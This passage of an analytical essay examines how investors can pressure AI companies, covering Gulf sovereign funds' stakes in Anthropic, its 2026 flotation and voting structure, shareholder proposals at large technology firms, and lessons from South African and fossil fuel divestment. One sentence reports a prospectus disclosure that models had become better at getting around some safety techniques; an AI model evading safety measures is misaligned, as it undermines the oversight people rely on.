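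The American Bazaar reports that Amodei wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment", would not build data centres in the region and would enforce Anthropic's usage policies there. He was happy to sell Claude to Gulf customers and thought this could improve health and help economies develop.

In the memo, Amodei accepted that the investment would enrich dictators, and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He also warned that authoritarian governments could use AI to gain military dominance or leverage over democracies.

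Amodei's main worry for Anthropic itself was "soft power". An investor who might join the next round does not need to threaten the company, because it already knows that a refusal could cost it money later. He expected that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to "some of these other things". He proposed seeing how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing, "and then hold firm if they ask."

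That puts a lot of trust in managers who had just relaxed their position because they needed money. A published cap on how much of Anthropic any one government could own would have been harder to abandon quietly.

### The critics' reply

Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the memo as evidence that companies that had promoted themselves as ethical were abandoning ethics as they competed for funding. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) compared Anthropic's investors with a policy paper the company published in May 2026. The paper argued that democracies must lead in AI, and focused on China. It did not mention that Abu Dhabi owned part of Anthropic.

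The United Arab Emirates bans political parties and has no free press. Journalists and researchers have linked Sheikh Tahnoun to the hacking and surveillance of dissidents. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that he agrees with Anthropic about restricting chip exports to China. But judging by its investors, he thinks the company's arguments about authoritarianism seem to come more from "a cynical policy position" than from a sincere passion for democracy.

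Anthropic declined to comment. It could answer that its argument is about who controls AI, and that an investor with 1% or 2% of the shares controls very little. The Intercept itself thought MGX's influence was probably limited.

That answer addresses the control investors might gain, but not the money they might make. MGX invests in AI companies and data centres, so it could sell its Anthropic shares and spend the $20 billion gain on computing that Abu Dhabi controls. Anthropic would then have helped an authoritarian government build its AI capacity, even if MGX had never asked Anthropic for anything.

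### Data centres, chips and access to models

A Gulf government may want more than shares, especially data centres on its own territory and American chips to put in them. Baker Institute (2026) describes how the region is using its natural resources and the capital they generate to become a major centre of AI infrastructure. An AI company can help by agreeing to rent computers in the data centres, which gives the project a customer and makes it easier to finance.

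OpenAI and xAI have both planned Gulf data centres with companies that invested in them or have ties to an investor. In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build. MGX, which has the same chairman as G42, had already invested in OpenAI. In November 2025 xAI and HUMAIN announced plans for a data centre of about 500 megawatts in Saudi Arabia, and HUMAIN invested $3 billion in xAI's next funding round.

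These decisions to build data centres in the Gulf are the ones that an investor's wishes are most likely to explain. But both companies badly needed computing, and the Gulf could offer energy, land and money, so they might have built there without the investments. No published term makes either investment conditional on a data centre. The investment and the data centre may have been parts of one deal that both sides wanted.

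Hosting an AI company's data centre can give a government more power over the company than owning a small stake in it does. An unhappy shareholder can complain or sell, while the host government can cut off the data centre's electricity, change the law that applies to it or send officials into the building, where copies of the company's models may be running. Amodei's distinction between accepting Gulf money and building data centres in the Gulf is therefore sensible.

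MGX also owns computing capacity outside the Gulf. Varghese reports that MGX and its partners bought Aligned Data Centers and committed another $5 billion to expand it. MGX is also planning up to 3 gigawatts of capacity in France with the French AI company Mistral and a state-owned bank. If Anthropic rented from a company that MGX partly owned, MGX would become a supplier as well as a shareholder, as Amazon and Google already are.

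Export licences are harder for an investor to obtain through an AI company, because the US government decides whether advanced chips can go to the Gulf, though the company can lobby for a licence or publicly oppose one. Anthropic was still calling for tight controls on chips for China in 2026, so Gulf investment had not visibly softened its position on China. Its May paper did not criticise the Emirates, as one would expect if MGX had soft power. But the US government treats China as its main rival and the Emirates as a partner, so an American company had good reason to focus on China anyway.

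G42 and MGX also seem to have access to Claude. The Intercept found from internet records that both had set up their systems to let staff use Anthropic's tools. The records do not show what the staff use Claude for, or whether either company gets anything an ordinary business customer would not.

### What the need for money changed

Anthropic's need for money affected its policy before any Gulf investor is known to have made a demand. The memo attributes the decision to the amount of capital available and the difficulty of competing without it. An investor with enough money could have had the same effect even if it had no votes and no wish to change what the company did.

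In hindsight, Anthropic may have needed Gulf money less than Amodei feared. It raised about $176 billion in total from its private rounds in February and May 2026 and its share sale that November. The share sale brought in $81.3 billion of that, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). MGX likely contributed between $5 billion and $23 billion, or 3% to 13% of the total, and other investors could probably have replaced that money.

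Amodei could not have known this in July 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller and had not yet raised the $13 billion. A Gulf fund's money was harder to replace then, so the fund would have had more influence. It would regain that influence if share prices fell and Anthropic needed new capital for its computing contracts. MGX's soft power therefore depends less on the size of its stake than on whether Anthropic expects to need its money again.

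### How a sovereign fund could press for safety

None of these funds is known to have made an investment conditional on safety. MGX said the money from Anthropic's May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research" (interpretability is the study of how models produce their answers). This describes Anthropic's plans for the money, and nothing suggests that MGX could take its share back if Anthropic spent it on something else. GIC's head of private equity praised Anthropic's safety record in February but announced no conditions.

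GIC had a good opportunity to set a condition then, because it was leading the round. It could have offered to pay in two parts, with the second released only after outside experts had tested Anthropic's next model and published their findings. SoftBank used a similar arrangement to press OpenAI to restructure. But Anthropic had plenty of other willing investors, so GIC might have lost its place in the round. The demand would have been much stronger if several large funds had made it together.

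GIC has less leverage over Anthropic now that it has paid and the company is listed. It plans to remain an investor, according to EconoTimes' *GIC Plans to Stay Invested in Anthropic After Nasdaq IPO* (2026). It can still discuss safety privately with Anthropic's managers, who have reason to listen if they expect to need more capital.

MGX has an unusual reason to care about safety, because it has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. If one of them caused a disaster and governments restricted the whole industry, MGX could lose money on all three. It also gains less than other investors when one of them takes customers from another, so it has less reason to want any of them to release a model early. But its data centres earn more when AI companies grow quickly.

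Anthropic would also have to be careful about what it told MGX, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun, is an intelligence chief. A report on a model's ability to break into computer systems could help prevent an accident, but it would also be useful to him in that role. MGX could avoid this problem by asking for an independent organisation to test the model and tell investors only whether it had passed.

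## Shareholders' votes at Anthropic and the large technology companies

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, so pension funds and private savers can now own part of the company, but they have almost no say in how it is run. Anthropic's seven founders can outvote them in any shareholder vote, and a separate trust chooses most of the directors. Founders can also outvote all other shareholders at Meta and Alphabet. At Microsoft and Amazon, shareholders could in principle outvote the managers.

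### Who can outvote whom at Anthropic

The cover pages of Anthropic's prospectus describe five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | the public, founders and other investors | one per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | yes |
| F | a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | no |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects and removes a majority of directors | no |
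| N | mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | none, except where the law requires | yes |
| E | employees other than the founders | only on certain limited matters | no |

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats and the trust fills the other four (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). According to the filing, holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Lichtenberg also reports that the founders' share keeps its 50.1% however many new shares Anthropic issues, and that it lapses only if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it.

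The founders' real majority is larger, because each also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies about 17 billion shares in all. Amazon (14.6%), Google (13.4%) and the fund together hold a third of those shares, all non-voting. That leaves at most 11.3 billion Class A shares, of which the founders own about 15%, bringing their share of the vote to roughly 57%. Investors in the flotation paid $93.5 billion for 1.127 billion shares, which carry about 5% of the general vote.

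The trust exists to keep Anthropic to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. The four current trustees are Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. A fifth seat is vacant.

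Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, and more as time passed or the company reached fundraising milestones. Since February 2026, it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors.

The trust fully controls only three of the board's seven seats. For the fourth seat, which gives the trust its majority, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice of director or its decision to remove that director without cause. Anthropic's employees then decide by a vote, according to 凤凰网, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In a serious dispute, the staff could therefore decide who has the majority.

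### If every outside shareholder agreed

Suppose a pension fund proposes that outside experts test every new Claude model before release. If the founders vote against the proposal and every other shareholder votes for it, it gets about 43% of the vote and fails.

The outside shareholders could win if the founders were divided. When a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote, the votes of their special share are split in the same proportions as those of the Class A shares. Seven founders cannot split evenly, so this would happen only if at least one abstained or left. Even if the outside shareholders won, most shareholder proposals in the United States are only advisory, and the board can ignore them.

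Suppose Anthropic holds back a finished model for three months because it behaves dangerously in tests. Competitors gain customers, and every outside shareholder wants the model released. The decision belongs to the managers and the board, so shareholders don't vote on it. The outside shareholders could try to replace the three directors they help elect, but the founders can re-elect those directors.

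A shareholder lawsuit would also be difficult. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. Directors who delay a dangerous model can cite that duty in their defense.

If the founders joined the investors in wanting the model released, the trust's four directors could still outvote the other three. But if the founders and the trust's directors all wanted to release a model that every outside shareholder thought dangerous, those shareholders could not stop them.

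### The flotation

On 18 November, Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders who sold shares received the rest (Anthropic, 2026). Seven companies also bought $26 billion of non-voting shares: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip maker TSMC. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from both sales after fees.

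Before the sale, Google and AMD had agreed to provide Anthropic with money later, and AMD's money depended on the delivery of its chips. Zinner calculates that $12.5 billion of what they paid in November counted towards those agreements. Anthropic received that money at once and no longer has to meet the conditions attached to it.

The share price has since swung widely. It closed at $97 on the first day, 17% above the offer price (Bhuiyan, 2026, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*), and at $88.91 the next day. Fortune reported that it fell below $83 within a week and had risen about 45% from there, to around $120, by 4 December.

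### Calls for a delay

Investors have the most leverage before they pay, and several public officials acted before Anthropic's IPO. In October Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause the IPO until it had dealt with concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360, *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Anthropic contacted him within days, according to a social media post relayed by 24/7 Wall St. (*Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO*, 2026). There is no public sign that the talks led to a concession, and the IPO went ahead five weeks later.

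Others followed in November. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, published a letter urging caution. It had already asked Morgan Stanley, a lead bank, to postpone the sale. Officials from five Democratic-led states asked Anthropic to explain how it could warn of catastrophic risks from AI and still go public, according to *Anthropic上市前遭质疑* by the Chinese financial news service 财联社 (2026).

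Levine had also tried to influence SpaceX. In May he and the heads of two other large public pension systems wrote to Elon Musk about the company's plans to go public. Together their funds managed more than $1 trillion, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). The three officials called the proposed control structure "extreme" and asked Musk to remove provisions that would weaken shareholders' protections, Reuters reported in the Miami Herald.

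Levine said Musk never answered. Before SpaceX set a share price, investors had ordered more shares than it was selling, according to Bloomberg (2026). Anthropic was more polite than SpaceX, but both companies went public without making the changes the officials wanted.

The first section's rule for threats explains why. Suppose the three pension systems had planned to put 0.5% of their assets into Anthropic's flotation and all withdrew. Anthropic would have lost $5 billion of orders, about 6% of an $81 billion sale. Investors had ordered far more shares than Anthropic was selling, so others would have bought those shares at nearly the same price.

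Financial leaders from five states have since asked the companies that run the main stock indexes to delay adding Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Five U.S. state leaders want to delay Anthropic’s index entry* (2026), published on 8 December. Funds that track an index must buy the shares in it, so a delay would postpone a large amount of automatic buying. But the officials were worried about the risk to investors after the swings in SpaceX's share price, and a delay on those grounds would give Anthropic no particular reason to change its safety practices.

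### The Center for AI Safety's statement

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the best-known protest against the flotation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which appeared on 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price. It accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, staff and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

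The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding ahead of the sale. Constantin's *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) reports that the center accused Anthropic of weakening its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules that set its safety precautions, in February 2026 by dropping its commitments to pause development on its own. The center also accused it of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage.

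The signatories disagree about much else. They include the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the safety researcher Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants faster AI development. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

Demand for the shares did not visibly suffer, but the two order figures are poor evidence of the statement's effect because both came before it. Orders were about six times the shares available on 12 November, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), and nearly seven times by 16 November, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*.

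Oversubscription figures are also a poor measure of demand. In *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, Kedrosky (2026) explains that investors ask for far more shares than they want because they expect to receive only a fraction. Their orders are not binding, and Kedrosky once bid for all the shares in Facebook's flotation. If investors asked for three times what they wanted, orders for seven times the shares on offer would mean real demand for a little over twice the supply.

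After the statement, Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had last published, the banks took all the extra shares they were allowed, and the shares rose on the first day of trading. The statement might have discouraged some buyers and lowered the price, but not enough to disrupt the sale.

Investors had little chance to respond to the statement. Large funds had spent weeks studying the company, and most had placed their orders before the statement appeared. The statement also added little to what they had already read about the danger of AI. Anthropic had warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and had said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, as Nolan reported.

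There is no public sign that Anthropic made a commitment in response. The signatories urged people to reject Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power", but they did not say what the company would have to do to satisfy them, or ask investors to stay away until it had done so. It would have been a much better test of investors' leverage if the signatories had demanded that Anthropic restore its commitments to pause, and several large funds had withheld their orders until it agreed. The statement may still affect Anthropic's reputation with staff and lawmakers, who matter more to the company than any one shareholder.

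### How a share price presses a company without votes

Shareholders who cannot win a vote can still sell their shares. A lower share price doesn't directly take cash from the company, but it does raise some of its costs.

A falling share price can make it harder for AI companies to keep staff, because they pay them partly in shares. Suppose Anthropic promises an engineer 10,000 shares when the price is $100, and the price then falls to $70. The award is now worth $700,000 instead of $1 million. To restore its value, Anthropic must give the engineer about 4,300 more shares, which leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. If it refuses, the engineer may leave for a competitor whose shares are rising.

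A company's share price also affects its fundraising. To raise $60 billion, Anthropic would have to issue 500 million new shares at $120 each, or a billion at $60 each. Campaigns urging investors to sell a company's shares try to raise its cost of capital this way, but they have had limited success.

A low share price is unlikely to hurt Anthropic soon. The company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including unused credit, and the flotation added about $117 billion, for a total of about $264 billion. Its computing and other contracts require $70.7 billion in the first year and an average of $117 billion a year from then until the end of 2030. It could therefore make those payments for about two and a half years without any revenue from customers, though it would also have salaries and other bills to pay. A low share price will matter much more if revenue is lower than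 expected and Anthropic needs investors again before 2030.

The founders also have a personal stake in the share price. At $83 a share, each founder's Class A shares are worth about $20 billion. They have pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity, which would leave each with about $4 billion, so a fall in the price would leave both them and the causes they support with less money. The Public Benefit Fund's shares are worth about $70 billion at the same price. Someone who wants to do as much good as possible with that money might hesitate to delay a profitable model, even if they don't care about personal wealth.

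This pressure will usually favour growth, because investors can see next quarter's revenue much more easily than judge the risk of a disaster. It could favour caution after a serious accident had already done harm, if investors expected lawsuits, lost customers or a government ban.

### Companies that pay for AI from other profits

Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon rely much less on new investors than Anthropic does. In 2024, before the largest increases in AI spending, they together made about $310 billion in profit. Alphabet alone made $100 billion, more than two thirds of what Anthropic raised from investors before going public.

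| Company | Profit in 2024 | Main source of profit | Who controls the votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | $100 billion | advertising | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half |
| Microsoft | $88 billion (year to June) | business software and cloud services | one vote per share, no controlling holder |
| Meta | $62 billion | advertising | Mark Zuckerberg holds about 61% |
| Amazon | $59 billion | cloud services and retail | one vote per share, no controlling holder |

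The large technology companies can pay for an unpopular AI project for years without persuading anybody to buy new shares. They still use some outside money. Meta, for example, sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 to help fund its spending. But lenders look mainly at whether the advertising business can repay them, and have little reason to ask how Meta tests its models.

Shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, and several have concerned AI. The results are hard to compare because some founders hold extra votes. In 2024 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Meta to report on the risk that generative AI would spread misinformation. The proposal won about 17% of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg, whose board opposed it, held about 61%, which left 39% for everyone else. Support among the other shareholders was therefore at least 17 ÷ 39, or 44%. It was probably higher,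 because some small shareholders don't vote, which raises Zuckerberg's share of the votes cast.

In December 2024, Microsoft's shareholders voted on a proposal from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, for a report on how the company obtains data to train AI. The proposal won about 36% of the vote. That was more than twice the overall support for the Meta proposal, though Meta's independent shareholders were at least as favourable.

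Both proposals failed, and both asked only for a report, so neither would have stopped a model's release or set a safety standard. Still, 36% support at Microsoft is a warning to managers, because another 15 percentage points would make a majority. At Meta, the same proposal could fail even if every independent shareholder voted for it.

Founders' votes also make it harder for shareholders to bring a proposal back. Under rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, adopted in 2020, a company can leave a repeated proposal off the ballot if shareholders have voted on it once in the past five years and it won less than 5% at its latest vote. The threshold rises to 15% after two votes and 25% after three or more. At Meta, 25% of all votes is about 64% of the independent ones, so the company could exclude a proposal that most independent shareholders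 supported.

The SEC has also given companies more freedom to refuse proposals. A company that wanted to leave out a proposal used to ask the SEC's staff whether they objected, and the staff judged each case. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop judging most of these requests for the season ending in September 2026. A company could instead get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for leaving the proposal out. Shareholders who disagreed could still sue, but suing costs far more than writing a proposal.

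Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's flotation cannot file a shareholder proposal until November 2027. The 2020 rules require an investor to hold at least $25,000 of shares for a year before filing, or smaller amounts for longer.

### Whom the insulation protects

Limits on shareholders' votes are common and becoming more so. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with more than one class also outperformed comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years. That helps explain why investors accept such terms, though it isn't evidence about safety. The gap may simply exist because the most promising companies are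 the ones that can demand these terms.

The argument for insulating Anthropic's board from shareholders is that safety measures cost money now and mostly benefit people who own no shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to adapt corporate governance to the unusual challenges of AI that could transform society. If every Anthropic share carried one vote, Amazon and Google, which both sell competing models, would together have 28% of the votes. Other investors would have good financial reasons to side with them against an expensive delay. Under the actual structure, a cautious board could hold back a model without its members fearing that shareholders would remove them.

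The argument against this structure is that it also protects a board that is not cautious. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that it leaves decisions about safety and acceptable uses to a small group. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in a statement quoted by Constantin that the signatories all see a risk when a company comes to believe that its power benefits everyone. Shareholders who share that fear cannot correct the company by voting.

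Anthropic's record gives the critics some support. The company dropped its commitments to pause in the same month that the trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors, and nine months before the company had public shareholders, so insulation from shareholders' votes did not preserve those commitments. Investors may still have influenced the decision, since Anthropic was raising $30 billion that month, but any influence would have come through the company's need for money, which the trust cannot remove.

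The trust makes Anthropic different from Meta, where one person can outvote all other shareholders on everything, including the choice of directors. Anthropic's founders would have to persuade at least one director whom the trust had chosen. How much this limits the founders depends on whether the trustees learn about problems in time and are willing to replace directors who ignore them. Two of the four trustees joined only in June and October 2026, and there is no public case of the trust overruling the founders. Anthropic could make the trust easier to judge by disclosing when the trustees object to a decision and how the board responds.

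## Divestment from South Africa and from fossil fuels

Shareholders who can't outvote a company's founders can still sell their shares. Divestment means selling a company's shares, or refusing to buy them, because of an objection to what the company does. Campaigners used it against apartheid in South Africa and later against coal, oil and gas companies. Selling existing shares seems to have done the targets very little harm, but refusing to lend did far more, both to South Africa and to some coal companies.

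### Selling shares over South Africa

Under apartheid, South Africa gave people different rights according to their race. Campaigners abroad asked universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in companies that did business there. By the end of 1988, 23 American states, 19 counties and 79 cities had adopted economic measures against the country, according to Coulibaly's Federal Reserve paper *Effects of Financial Autarky and Integration*. California alone had announced it would gradually sell $11 billion of holdings in companies with South African ties.

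*The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets* (Teoh, Welch and Wazzan, 1999) is the standard test of whether the South Africa campaign hurt anyone financially. It is an event study, which compares how a share moved when news came out with how it would normally have moved given the rest of the market. It covers news of laws against dealing with South Africa, pressure from shareholders, and companies' own decisions to leave the country. If investors had expected the campaign to cost companies money, the shares of banks and firms with South African operations should have fallen on news of new pressure.

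Teoh and colleagues found that divestment had little discernible effect on the shares of companies that did business in South Africa, or on the country's own financial markets. They attribute this to how little of the companies' business was there. If a company made 1% of its profits in South Africa and lost all of them, its share price should fall by about 1%, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading.

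An event study can miss much of divestment's effect. If investors already expect a pension fund to sell, the price moves before the announcement. Managers may also give in to protesters even if the campaign never affects the share price. American companies did leave South Africa. Coulibaly cites estimates that 350 to 400 had direct investments there in January 1984 and only 136 in mid-1988. But they had other reasons to leave, including riots and a collapsing currency in South Africa and new laws in the United States. The study is therefore good evidence that divestment did not make capital expensive for these companies, but much weaker evidence about whether it influenced their managers.

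### The loans that banks refused to renew

On 31 July 1985 Chase Manhattan, a large American bank, stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers and stopped making new loans to private ones. The rand lost 11.5% of its value within a few hours of the news, according to The Press' *Bank opts out, rand falls* (1985). Another American bank, Security Pacific, followed the next day. Others did so during August, and British banks began to hold back in the middle of the month.

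*The Origins and Implications of South Africa's Continuing Financial Crisis* (Hirsch, 1989) gives the best account of why this did so much damage. South Africa owed foreigners about $24 billion, and the share due within a year had grown from 49% in 1980 to 72% in 1985. South African interest rates were very high, so local banks borrowed dollars for a few months at a time and lent the money at home for longer. This was profitable as long as foreign banks kept renewing the loans and the rand did not fall too far.

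Both conditions failed in August. President P. W. Botha gave a speech on 15 August that offered black South Africans nothing, and the rand fell by 20% the next morning. Barclays National, the country's largest bank, reported that foreign banks were asking for more than South Africa's gold and currency reserves could cover (NZPA-Reuter, *Banks squeeze South Africa*). The government closed the stock and currency markets on 27 August, and on 2 September it suspended repayment of $10 billion of the $14 billion in short-term debt.

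Lenders had this effect because their loans fell due. If a bank declines to renew $10 billion of loans to a company with $3 billion in cash, the company has to find another $7 billion by the due date or default. When an investor sells the company's shares instead, somebody else buys them and the company doesn't have to pay anything.

Lenders also react differently from shareholders when one of them leaves. A falling share price attracts buyers, who limit the fall. But when one bank leaves a borrower that cannot repay everyone, the remaining banks are less likely to get their money back, so they have a reason to leave too. Under the first section's rule, a threat is weak when the target can replace the money. In August 1985, the departure of the first few banks made their money almost impossible to replace.

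Hirsch thinks Chase's main motive was "no doubt" fear of not getting repaid, and the bank was probably not trying to end apartheid. But he also gives the campaign some credit. Years of political pressure at home were one reason American banks had moved to short-term loans, along with Mexico's default in 1982 and uncertainty about South Africa's future. Those loans put the banks in a position to leave quickly. By August 1985, 85% of American banks' lending to South Africa was short-term, compared with 57% for British banks and 31% for German ones.

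South Africa's creditors then had a chance to demand reform. Paul Volcker, the Federal Reserve chairman, wrote to a member of Congress in September that South African officials seemed to see a link between political progress at home and an orderly settlement of the debt (Volcker (1985)). In December Archbishop Desmond Tutu and two other church leaders asked the banks not to reschedule the loans without fundamental reform. The banks would not say exactly which reforms they wanted, only that there had to be enough to satisfy Western public opinion.

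The government promised several reforms in January 1986 and lifted its limited state of emergency just before the last round of talks in March. Soon after the banks agreed to new terms, the government imposed a wider emergency. The banks' demands had been vague, and once they had signed, they had no further payment to withhold. In March 1987 the banks agreed to leave most of the debt frozen until 1990 and apparently made no political demands.

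South Africa had some power over its lenders too. It could stop paying its debts, and in 1986 its ambassador in London warned that it might do so again if the lenders' governments imposed sanctions. Some lending also continued. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated the apartheid years, found that Swiss banks played an especially important role during the debt crisis. Most banks that ended their lending made an exception for trade credits, the loans that pay for imports. A senior finance official said that losing access to international payments would have put the country "on a barter system overnight".

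Still, the damage lasted. Coulibaly found that before 1985, money flowed into South Africa at about 2% of national output a year, and that it then flowed out at about the same rate until 1993. During the outflow, output per worker averaged 9.5% less than if it had kept growing at its earlier pace. That figure overstates the banks' effect because, as Coulibaly acknowledges, trade sanctions and political unrest occurred in the same period. It is harder to say how much the financial squeeze contributed to the end of apartheid. In 1989, Hirsch argued that economic weakness could push the state into serious reform. Reform came in the early 1990s, but only after Botha had a stroke and resigned, and after years of mass resistance inside the country.

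### Fossil fuels: pledges, money and stigma

The fossil fuel campaign began on American campuses around 2011. By 2023 about 1,600 institutions, with combined assets of around $40 trillion, had made some commitment to divest, according to the campaign's Global Fossil Fuel Divestment Commitments Database. That total is the value of everything those institutions own, including government bonds and buildings. Many of the institutions promised to give up only coal. If fossil fuel shares made up 3% of their assets (an invented figure), they could have sold at most $1.2 trillion.

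The fossil fuel industry has no general shortage of capital. The 65 largest banks committed $869 billion to fossil fuel companies in 2024, $162 billion more than the year before, according to *Banking on Climate Chaos*, an annual report by environmental groups. The International Energy Agency expected about $1.1 trillion of investment in fossil fuels in 2025. Investment might have been higher without the divestment campaign, so these totals don't rule out an effect.

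Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury of Oxford University predicted much of this in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013). They expected the direct effect on share prices to be small, because universities and public pension funds owned too little of the industry and other investors would buy the shares they sold. They considered coal somewhat more exposed than oil and gas, because its shares were harder to sell.

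They thought stigma was the greater threat. A company with a bad name may lose staff, suppliers and customers, and politicians may not want to be seen helping it. It may then struggle to get licences, or face new laws. Restrictive legislation had followed almost every earlier campaign they reviewed, including those over tobacco and South Africa. Selling shares is therefore mainly a way to get attention. But the argument is hard to test, because an industry that enough people dislike will probably attract both divestment and restrictive laws, even if neither causes the other.

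Some later research does find an effect on new capital. Theodor Cojoianu and colleagues (2021) compared 33 countries from 2000 to 2015 and found that oil and gas companies raised less new capital where institutions had pledged more money to divestment. However, countries with many pledges may also have had stricter climate policies or fewer good oil projects. The researchers tried to account for such differences, but a comparison of countries can rarely rule them all out.

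Daniel Green and Boris Vallee of Harvard Business School studied banks that had adopted policies against lending to coal companies. Coal companies that depended on the strictest of these banks then borrowed less than other coal companies and were more likely to close plants. This evidence is more convincing because it compares coal companies with one another, and they faced much the same coal prices. As in South Africa, the pressure came from lenders.

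### What happens when some investors refuse a share

If some investors refuse to own a company's shares, the others have to own more of them. That exposes more of their money to one kind of risk, so they want a higher return, which they get by paying a lower price. The company must then offer that higher return whenever it sells new shares, and it should drop projects that no longer earn enough to provide it.

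The question is how much higher the return has to be. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, derive a formula from the standard theory of share prices. They call the companies that some investors refuse "dirty" and the rest "clean". The formula gives the increase in the gap between the returns that investors require from the two groups:

**increase ≈ MRP × V × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)**

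- **MRP** is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares compared with a safe asset. It measures how much they charge for bearing risk.
- **V** is the dirty companies' share of the value of the whole market.
- **γ** (gamma) is the fraction of investors' wealth that refuses dirty shares.
- **ρ** (rho) is the correlation between the returns of dirty and clean shares. It is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated.

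The term γ/(1 − γ) is the extra amount each remaining investor must hold, as a fraction of their original holding. Suppose 100 equally rich investors own $1 each of dirty shares. If two of them sell, the other 98 must hold about $1.02 each, or 2% more. If 80 sell, the other 20 must hold $5 each, or 400% more.

Multiplying by V turns this into a share of the investor's whole portfolio. If the holdings make up a quarter of the portfolio, an extra 2% of them equals only about 0.5% of the whole.

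The last term, 1 − ρ², is the part of the dirty shares' risk that clean shares cannot offset. An investor who buys more oil shares can sell some clean shares that rise and fall with them, and so take on little extra risk. If clean and dirty shares are perfectly correlated, the term is zero and divestment does not change the required return. The full formula also contains the ratio of the dirty shares' variance to the market's, which drops out here because the two are about equally volatile.

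In their own calculation, Berk and van Binsbergen set the risk premium at 6%, V at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93. They took the dirty group to be the American companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its index for responsible investors. The result is

0.06 × 0.27 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.000045,

or about 0.0045 percentage points a year. They report 0.44 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and the small difference comes from rounding the correlation. A company that sold $10 billion of new shares would have to earn about $440,000 a year more on the money, which would not change any plan.

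| Case | Investors who refuse | Dirty share of the market | Correlation | Increase, in basis points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Dirty means any share that no socially conscious fund holds | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Highest industry estimate of responsible investors | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 |
| Four fifths of investors refuse | 80% | 27% | 0.93 | nearly 90 |

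The last row applies their formula to the level of participation that they think a campaign would have to exceed to have a significant effect. By one account that Hirsch cites, the 1986 agreement raised the interest on South Africa's frozen bank loans by 1 to 1.25 percentage points. That is more than 200 times the main estimate, though much of the increase was a charge for the risk of default.

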